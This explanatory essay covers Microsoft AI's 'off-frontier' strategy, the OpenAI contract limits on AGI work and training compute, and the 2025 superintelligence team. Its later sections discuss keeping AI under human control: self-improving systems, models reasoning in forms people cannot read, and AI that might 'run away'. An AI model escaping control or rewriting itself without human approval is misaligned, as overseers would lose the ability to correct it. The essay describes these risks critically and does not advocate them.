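# Microsoft AI's "off-frontier" model strategy and its turn toward superintelligence

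## What Microsoft's contract with OpenAI let it build, 2019 to early 2025

Microsoft created its Microsoft AI division in March 2024, under Mustafa Suleyman, to run its consumer AI products and train its own AI models. In April 2025 Suleyman named the division's approach to models "off-frontier". It would deliberately build models three to six months behind frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date, because doing so cost less. In November 2025 he changed course and announced a team to build frontier models. The team's stated goal is "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance, mostly in specific domains, with limited autonomy and under human control.

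Since 2019, Microsoft had been paying OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, for rights to its models. The partnership also limited what Microsoft could build itself, which, along with cost, kept it off the frontier. Outsiders knew little about those limits when Suleyman argued for staying behind the frontier.

### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft executives were complaining about OpenAI in early 2018, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. (The record is partial, because Musk's side chose the exhibits.) Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. A year later he had changed his mind, in large part because of Google. In a June 2019 email, Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into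 how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

Nadella said in a deposition that Bill Gates did not want the OpenAI deal and was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Gates had thus suggested an in-house effort from the start, but Nadella and Scott turned it down because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising research available.

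Microsoft and OpenAI signed a deal in July 2019 worth $1 billion, with an option for a second billion. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Microsoft (2019) presented the investment mainly as a way to build up Azure, its cloud business, and Fortune (2019) noted that some of the cash might come back to Microsoft as cloud purchases. However, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune that "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology."

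Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in the company, which it did not disclose until 2023. It invested a further $10 billion in January 2023, bringing the total to about $13 billion. By late 2024, a source had told the news site The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

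These rights made a frontier model of Microsoft's own seem redundant. Microsoft put OpenAI's models into Bing, Windows and Office under the Copilot brand. It also lacked spare computing capacity. GeekWire reported that Nadella, testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing resources away from its own AI teams. He described the arrangement as "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development".

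Nadella testified for a defendant and had every reason to stress how much Microsoft had risked, but he had expressed the same worry in an April 2022 email, long before any trial. He did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM had let a young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

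### The AGI clause

Under the licence, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change once OpenAI had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. This condition became known as the AGI clause. Its public origin is OpenAI's announcement of the deal, in which the company wrote that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2019).

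That makes the definition of AGI worth a great deal of money. The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced this wording to OpenAI's 2018 charter. The coverage describes no test for whether a system meets the definition, and OpenAI's board had the power to declare that AGI had been achieved.

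Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes its commercial rights as becoming void. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, says Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but lost later ones, and GeekWire's reading of the court papers is closer to this account. Even that would have hurt Microsoft, because its products ran on OpenAI's newest models and could not have relied on older ones for long.

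In 2023 the two companies added a second definition of AGI, based on profit. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A later report by the same outlet, which The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarised in June 2025, named the term "sufficient AGI" and put Microsoft's own share of those maximum profits at $92 billion at the time. OpenAI's board could judge the systems capable of generating the required profits before they had done so, but Microsoft had to approve the method for assessing this.

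It is unclear from the reports whether the profit test replaced the original definition or was added to it. A replacement would have given Microsoft a trigger it could partly control instead of a vague one. An addition, which is what the 2025 report describes, would have given OpenAI's board another way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights. The clause remained in the contract, in changing forms, until a new agreement in April 2026.

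Under the clause, progress in OpenAI's research made Microsoft's licence more useful but also brought Microsoft closer to losing it.

### The bar on pursuing AGI

The contract also ruled out the natural insurance, an AGI effort inside Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. The Decoder repeated the claim in the same summary. Two months before the Journal's report, Suleyman had presented staying behind the frontier as a choice.

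Stronger confirmation came on 6 November 2025, shortly after a new agreement had lifted the restriction. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), based on an interview with Suleyman, reported that the earlier deal had prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reported the same that day.

The scope of the ban is less certain, but it probably kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, even without OpenAI's research. Ticong describes it at one point as a ban on developing AGI with that research, which would have left Microsoft free to try from scratch. Later in the same article, however, Ticong calls it a ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI, and neither Axios nor Bloomberg mentions any condition.

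The Decoder gives 2030 as the year in which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to expire. If that date and the end date of Microsoft's AGI restriction are both right, the bargain was that Microsoft would not pursue AGI for as long as it could use OpenAI's work.

### The cap on training compute

A promise not to pursue AGI is hard to police because the leading labs regard training large language models as a route to AGI, and there is no clear point at which that training becomes the pursuit of AGI. Microsoft also had a limit on computation, which is much easier to check.

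Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI capped how large a model Microsoft could train by setting a computing threshold. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this in Fortune on 6 November 2025, in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

To see what such a cap does, it helps to know how people count the computation that goes into a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. For language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

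C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one token, and N counts only these active parameters. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

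A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, requires 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²², FLOP of training compute. If a contract capped compute at exactly that number, a company could still train a model twice as large, but only on half as much text. It could keep increasing size and cutting text up to a point, but a huge model trained on very little text performs poorly. A compute cap therefore allows a model of any size but limits how good it can be with a given set of training methods, and only better methods can raise that limit.

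Fortune describes the limit as a number of calculations *per second*, which measures how fast the hardware runs rather than the total computation used in training. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPS" can stand for either. A cluster doing 10¹⁸ useful operations a second would finish training the invented model in about 17 hours, and one a tenth as fast would need about a week, but both would use the same training compute. If the contract had limited only the speed, Microsoft could have got round it by training for longer. A cap meant to restrict how large a model Microsoft trains has to apply to the total, and Fortune's own explanation later mentions cumulative computing power.

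Fortune gave no figure for the cap, and no press report seems to have supplied one since. The public release of the 2019 contract may not reveal the figure, because Fortune does not say whether the cap dates from 2019 or from a later round of investment. It is also not known whether the limit rose over time. A fixed limit would have restricted Microsoft more each year, as the leading labs kept increasing the compute behind their best models. The 2025 agreement kept a compute limit only for AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology. Ticong writes that the new threshold is well above the systems then in training, but also gives no number.

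### Suleyman's division in 2024

Before joining Microsoft, Suleyman helped build two AI companies. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought four years later, and he became one of its public faces. DeepMind put him on leave in 2019 after staff complained about his management, for which he later apologised. He then led AI product management at Google until 2022. His next company, Inflection AI, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and made Pi, a chatbot designed for supportive conversation. Pi had a million daily users, but Suleyman admitted that it had no working business model.

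In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*, saw the hires as another step in building up Microsoft's in-house AI. But the job Suleyman described to Bass was to bring Copilot into Windows and make Bing more conversational, using OpenAI's models. He said the world already had plenty of cutting-edge models and "the real challenge we have is turning those models into actual products today". Nadella similarly stressed post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from its main body of text.

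In May 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was training a large language model called MAI-1, and that Suleyman was supervising the work. The model would have roughly 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 70 billion for the smaller open models from Meta and Mistral. Microsoft had paid $650 million for rights to Inflection's intellectual property, and MAI-1 might draw on Inflection's training data, but two Microsoft employees said it was a new model. The Information judged it large enough to compete with the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and called it Microsoft's first such effort since investing $10 billion in OpenAI.

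Scott played the news down, writing that Microsoft would keep working closely with OpenAI and keep training its own models. Goldman (2024), in Fortune's AI newsletter, took MAI-1 as a sign that Microsoft "isn't taking any chances".

Because MAI-1's training compute is unknown, the model does not prove that the contract was only a minor obstacle. Training it would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per trillion tokens of text if all 500 billion parameters were active, and a tenth of that if only a tenth were active. The reports give neither the active share nor the amount of text, so it would be impossible to tell how close MAI-1 came to the cap even if the cap were public. A model can also compete with GPT-4 without being an attempt at AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reportedly developing MAI-1 AI model with 500B parameters* (2024) reported that MAI-1 might appear that same month, but the model was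 late and had not been released by the end of the year.

Most of the models Microsoft trained in these years were smaller. Axios mentions compact language models alongside work on images and voice. The Decoder's summary traces Phi, the best-known family of small models, to the failure of Arrakis, a more efficient model OpenAI had been working on that was supposed to make products like the Bing chatbot cheaper to run. Microsoft then began making cheap models itself.

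Suleyman's team also tried to reproduce OpenAI's work but had trouble. The Decoder reports that he complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and raised the matter with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

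Judging by what Suleyman later told Goldman and Kahn, his division had begun what he called a "self-sufficiency effort" by about the end of 2024. The aim was for Microsoft to be able to train the models it needs without relying on OpenAI. Because the cap was still in force, the division could only train models below a size OpenAI had agreed to.

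## April 2025: the case for building models three to six months late

On 4 April 2025, Suleyman announced updates to Copilot at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event at its headquarters in Redmond. The same day he told Steve Kovach of CNBC, in an interview reproduced in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025), that it was "cheaper to give a specific answer" once other labs had been at the frontier for three or six months. He called this approach "off-frontier" and said Microsoft's strategy was "to really play a very tight second" because the models took so much capital. He argued that building the world's best model first would be "very, very expensive" and would needlessly duplicate work, since Copilot already ran on OpenAI's models. He also said waiting would let Microsoft concentrate on specific uses.

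Suleyman also called it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to be able to "do AI self-sufficiently" in the long term, but the headlines focused on the delay and left this out. He said he thought in periods of five and ten years, and expected Microsoft to stay "deeply partnered with OpenAI" until at least 2030. So the plan was to rely on OpenAI for the best models for the rest of the decade while learning to operate without it.

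### How far behind that is

How much quality a model loses by being three to six months late depends on how fast the frontier is moving. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a lag of three to six months is about 3.5 to 7 points. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, so a six-month lag at the new rate equals more than a year of progress at the old one.

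The frontier moves in jumps, though. On the day of the interview the top model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released four days earlier, with 144.6 points. A company exactly three months behind would have matched OpenAI's o1, at 142.7, and one six months behind would have matched o1-mini, at 136.6. The gap was therefore 2 points or 8, depending on which end of Suleyman's range one takes. Twelve days later OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1, and the same two lags became gaps of about 4 and 10 points. (The scores have margins of error of a few points, so the smallest of these gaps may be noise.)

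In April 2025, "off-frontier" was still mostly a target for Microsoft, which had yet to release a model of its own in this range. Its newest model in Epoch's table at the time was Phi-4, from December 2024, with 131.0 points. OpenAI had passed that score in September 2024, so by the day of the interview Phi-4 was almost seven months and 14 points behind. Phi-4 is only a rough guide to what Microsoft could do, because it is a small model from Microsoft Research, outside Suleyman's division.

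### What waiting saves

A follower can avoid some of the dead ends that a frontier lab has to pay for, because it knows that a result is possible and often has some idea how to achieve it. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, calls this a fast-follower or proof-of-concept effect. For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below the full o1.

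R1 shows that a follower can move quickly, but its scores don't measure how much DeepSeek saved. Leaders also have little reason to publish their failures, so followers learn mostly from what worked, and sometimes can't learn even that. Suleyman's team had struggled to understand OpenAI's chain-of-thought methods despite Microsoft's contractual rights to the technology. Staying within six months of the leaders is also difficult. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the top closed models on cybersecurity.

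Suleyman later told Semafor that Microsoft was building its models with "zero distillation", because distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often leads to a dead end. If Microsoft did avoid distillation, it gave up one of the main ways a company can save money when catching up.

The other big saving is that any given level of AI performance gets cheaper with time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate is steady, then:

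cost after waiting *t* years = original cost ÷ 13^*t*

If the cost of answering a question falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.9 in three months (13^0.25) and 3.6 in six (13^0.5). A question that costs 10 cents when a model can first answer it would cost about 5.3 cents three months later and 2.8 cents after six.

This may understate the early savings, which matter most to a company building models only a few months late. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall by 66% a quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, and more slowly later. At the initial rate, the 10-cent question would cost 1.2 cents after six months. One explanation they offer is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. A customer would save that premium by waiting, but a company running its own model would not have paid it anyway.

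The 13-fold figure is also an average over very different cases. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found a fall of about 24-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another.

Companies at the frontier also benefit from falling costs. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. In the most striking example in Roodman and Bye's article, OpenAI cut the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test without having to stay off the frontier. In January 2025, an OpenAI model needed about 30 cents a question to reach that score. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model needed 0.04 cents.

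All of these figures are for running a model, but Suleyman's complaint about capital was at least as much about the cost of building one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that a developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, but pays for running the model each time someone uses it.

For training, the closest equivalent is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3-fold a year, but it covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated how fast the least compute needed to reach each level of performance had fallen. The median trend across performance levels was a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced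 AI, gives the same range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Divide by, after three months | Divide by, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13× | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Running a model, newly reached level (Roodman and Bye) | 75× | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Training compute, Ho and colleagues' estimate | 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Training compute, median (Scher) | 16× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
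| Training compute, weighted average (Scher) | 60× | 2.8 | 7.7 |

Waiting might therefore save from a quarter to almost nine-tenths of the training compute. Scher's higher figures are shaky. One reader objected that the results for individual levels varied absurdly, that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to running. But the same reader's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold, so the dispute was over how far the rate exceeds 3-fold.

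A follower that trains on a small budget may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

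Later figures support Suleyman on the cost of going first. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Why build a late model at all?

Suleyman was right that matching OpenAI's best models would have added little to Copilot, because Microsoft had already paid for access to them. But a general-purpose model six months behind OpenAI's would also duplicate OpenAI's work, and would be worse. If Microsoft had only wanted to avoid duplication, it should not have built one.

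A late model makes more sense if it is cheaper or faster at a particular job. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI boss confirms development of "off-frontier" AI models* mentions reports that Microsoft found GPT-4 too expensive and too slow for consumers. Few people asking Copilot to summarise an email need the best model, so the case for focusing on specific uses is strong for tasks like this.

The other good reason for a company to build its own model is practice. To be self-sufficient, it needs people who have trained large models, and they can't get that experience by licensing someone else's model. On this view, duplicating existing work was part of the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with calling the duplication unnecessary.

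### What a follower risks

Microsoft would be relying until 2030 on OpenAI, a company it had listed as a competitor since July 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI, which had depended on Azure alone for years, announced that it was working with Oracle, a rival cloud provider, on the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. Models only a few months behind OpenAI's would give Microsoft an inexpensive fallback if OpenAI raised its prices or withheld a model, because customers might tolerate a slightly worse product. Models two years behind would be too weak for this. Suleyman's strategy therefore reduced Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI only if his team could stay within six months of the frontier.

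The strategy required good researchers. Suleyman said he had "an incredibly strong AI team", but frontier labs would hire most of the people who can reproduce a frontier model within months. Some of them will work on a problem that others have already solved if the pay or the audience is large enough, and Copilot offered a large audience. It is hard to estimate how many would refuse.

The most serious risk is that the leaders speed up. If they use their own best models to do AI research, each generation could help them reach the next one sooner, and a company that planned to stay six months behind could fall further behind. For example, if the frontier had moved at 28 ECI points a year instead of 14, a six-month gap would have been 14 points instead of 7.

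There are some signs of this, though the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research, based on tests by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

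In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI-assisted research explains such gains. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks of the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

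Building models late was also less of a disadvantage for Microsoft than for most followers, because it could use OpenAI's models in its own research. The disadvantage would come mainly from what OpenAI withheld or had not yet finished.

### How people took it

Press reports differed on whether Microsoft was relying on OpenAI or leaving it. Windows Central thought Microsoft might be moving away from its dependence on OpenAI, and recalled that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had predicted this at the start of the year. Fudzilla's *Vole's AI boss says chasing the AI frontier is for mugs* (2025) called it a deliberate second-place strategy that left OpenAI "to blaze the trail" and saved Microsoft a fortune. Both readings fit what Suleyman said, since he wanted to rely on OpenAI for now and be able to leave later.

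Readers of the technology site Slashdot debated the strategy in the comments on *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models* (2025). Supporters thought it sensible to let others pay for the first costly mistakes, and one said that Microsoft's customers wanted a stable product more than the newest one. Critics saw imitation from a company that calls itself innovative. One called Microsoft "an inefficient follower" for spending $80 billion that year to follow others. That is a little unfair, because Microsoft's data centres also served its cloud customers, including OpenAI. But the spending does weaken the cost argument for building models later, since Microsoft was hardly avoiding the capital expense of AI.

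### The reason Suleyman did not give

The published interview gives cost as the reason for staying behind. It does not mention the contract, which at the time reportedly barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI until 2030 and capped the size of the models it could train. Windows Central and Fudzilla did not mention these limits either. Readers debating in April 2025 whether the strategy was wise therefore did not know how much choice Microsoft had.

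Even so, the cost argument was probably sincere. Suleyman made it again in April 2026, when he was free to aim for the frontier. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier".

But cost alone cannot explain how Microsoft would have *stayed* a tight second under a compute cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Suppose the leaders kept up that pace while Microsoft's cap never moved, and suppose the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold a year, Scher's median. Once the cap began to bind, Microsoft could have kept matching newer models only by waiting longer for each one. The extra wait added each year, *d*, measured in years, has to satisfy:

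4.1^(1 − *d*) = 16^*d*

The left side is the growth in the compute that leaders used to train the models Microsoft would be matching, and the right side is the compute saved by waiting longer. The solution is *d* ≈ 0.34, or about four months. (Using 60-fold or 3-fold instead of 16-fold gives about three or seven months, respectively.) A three-month lag would become seven months after a year, which is outside Suleyman's range. He could stay within that range for long only if the cap was still well above what his team was training, or if OpenAI agreed to raise it.

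## August to November 2025: the new OpenAI agreement and the superintelligence team

Microsoft AI began public tests of its own large language model, MAI-1-preview, on 28 August 2025, less than five months after Suleyman argued for staying behind the frontier. *Two in-house models in support of our mission* describes it as the division's first foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many products) "trained end-to-end". The model is a mixture of experts meant for consumers' everyday questions, and the division trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

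That is a small number for a leading lab. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used more than 100,000 such chips for Grok. Suleyman told Albergotti that careful choice of training data had left MAI-1-preview "punching way above its weight", and Microsoft said it performed at the level of the world's best models. But on launch day, users of LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, ranked it 13th for text, behind models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, as Pedchenko reported for the news site Oninvest. This roughly matched what Suleyman had promised in April, which was a fairly cheap model for a particular kind of user, some way behind the leaders.

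The chip count also gives a hint about the secret cap on Microsoft's training compute. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. There are about 2.6 million seconds in a month, so in that time 15,000 chips would do:

15,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Microsoft AI did not say how long the training took. But if training used all the chips for a month, and Microsoft kept to its contract, the cap was at least that high.

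By late August, Suleyman no longer sounded content to stay behind the frontier. He told Albergotti that Microsoft needed the in-house expertise "to create the strongest models in the world". On 11 September, he told a meeting of employees that Microsoft should be able to build its own "world class frontier models", large and small, and called the 15,000 chips "a tiny cluster". Warren reported in *Microsoft is making ‘significant investments’ in training its own AI models* that Suleyman hinted at clusters six to ten times larger. That would mean 90,000 to 150,000 H100s, about the scale xAI had used for Grok.

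He was describing an option more than a plan. APH Networks' *Microsoft Wants to Be 'Self-Sufficient' In AI, Plans to Expand Computing Power* quotes a leaked transcript of the meeting, in which he said Microsoft must be able to be self-sufficient "if we choose to", but should also be "very pragmatic" and use other companies' models where necessary. Warren mentions a report that Microsoft was about to add Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 Copilot after finding that some of them beat OpenAI's in Excel and PowerPoint.

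The old contract was still in force when Suleyman made these remarks, though he may have expected it to change. OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* mentions reports that Microsoft was holding out to protect its own interests.

### The agreement of 28 October

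OpenAI (2025) published the outcome in a joint statement with Microsoft on 28 October. Microsoft backed the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The terms that affect Microsoft's own models changed as follows:

| | Earlier contract | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Barred, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with third parties |
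| Limit on training compute | On Microsoft's models generally | Only on AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's technology |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | Reportedly until 2030, and at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Reportedly until 2030, and at risk once OpenAI declared AGI | Through 2030, or until verified AGI if that comes first |
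| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts must verify it |

The remaining compute limit applies only until OpenAI declares AGI, and the two companies described it as "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models. It could still matter soon. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute behind leading models grew 4.1-fold a year. If that rate continued and the limit were ten times the compute of the largest model of the day, leading models would pass it in about 20 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 1.6 years).

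Microsoft can avoid the limit by building without OpenAI's technology, but the statement doesn't include a way to check whether it has done so. Suleyman's researchers had worked with some access to OpenAI's methods for more than a year, and they can't unlearn them. If one of their models came close to AGI, the two companies could easily disagree about whose ideas were in it.

In the agreement, "research" covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, along with models it keeps for internal use. It excludes model architecture and weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these. Microsoft could therefore use OpenAI's finished models until the end of 2032, but would stop learning how OpenAI makes them by the end of 2030 at the latest, or sooner if AGI were verified. Verified AGI would also end Microsoft's exclusive rights and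 its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft could still run Copilot on OpenAI's models.

So the agreement let Microsoft build frontier models but made this less urgent. Suleyman presented this as an advantage, telling Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment", in which it could pursue its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI.

### The announcement of 6 November

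Nine days after the agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He would lead the team while continuing to run Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan, his co-founder at Inflection, would be chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn reported that the team already had researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman would not tell them how many chips the team had. According to Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025), he said only that Microsoft would spend "a lot of money".

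He told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models, which meant late 2026 to late 2027. Microsoft would therefore stay off the frontier for at least another year. In April 2026 he gave 2027 as the target, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

In his essay, Suleyman defined humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He meant systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one domain, and have limited autonomy. He preferred narrow systems because he thought they were easier to contain (secure and control) and to align (make them care enough about people not to harm them). He wrote that an AI that keeps improving itself would need to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity", and that he had met nobody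 who could explain reassuringly how to do that.

Medicine was his main example. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85% of case challenges from the New England Journal of Medicine, while doctors managed about 20% at best. He told Reuters he had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence" within two to three years, though it would still take breakthroughs. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that coordinates other models, so its score is evidence of what Microsoft can build on top of good models but little evidence of whether it can train them.

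The definition is less restrictive than it seems. His other examples were clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The companion would help people learn, work and feel supported, which is hardly a single domain. In a recruitment page from the same day, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) did not mention narrow domains and promised "the safest, most capable systems". The team was hiring for pre-training, post-training and multimodal work, as any lab building general-purpose models would.

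The word "superintelligence" is also a problem. In December Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that the industry uses it to mean a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at all tasks. An AI that only diagnoses illness would not meet that definition, however good it was.

### The frontier and the price of control

Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a culture focused on "the absolute frontier". The same day, Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that he said Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. For instance, people should be able to control models in language they understand. Models work internally with long lists of numbers, which no person can read. If a rival's models improved by doing more of their reasoning in that form, Microsoft would have to fall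 behind or drop the rule.

In the essay, Suleyman described a "collective action problem", in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster than those that exercise restraint. He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but told Axios "We are accelerationists" and agreed with David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, that America should speed up.

His remarks on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI, are the hardest to reconcile. Reuters reported that he was not chasing an "infinitely capable generalist" because he doubted anyone could control autonomous, self-improving machines. But he told Axios that performance gains would come from RSI, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should".

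Suleyman may have meant different things by self-improvement. A lab can use AI to write training code or to generate and grade practice problems, while people decide what goes into the next model. An AI that rewrites itself without human approval is far more dangerous. Suleyman did not make this distinction in the Axios interview, where he said only that deciding when to let systems learn on their own was "a difficult one to manage". In December he told Bloomberg that systems able to improve their own code, set their own goals or act autonomously would raise the level of risk, and he wanted companies to disclose how close they were to each of these capabilities.

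He also told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were "red lines", and that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system safe. He named no test for proving safety. The promise had little practical effect in 2025, because Microsoft had no such system and was at least a year from having a frontier model, but it would start to matter if the company caught up.

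### Why the strategy changed

The revised agreement explains why Suleyman announced the team in November, and perhaps why he had spoken of frontier models in September without mentioning AGI. He had complained about the compute cap, and Bloomberg wrote that the new terms allowed him "to go public with new goals". But the agreement doesn't explain why Microsoft wanted to change its strategy, since it could have kept building cheap models a few months behind the frontier. Suleyman already wanted to be able to build the world's strongest models in August, two months before the agreement was signed in late October.

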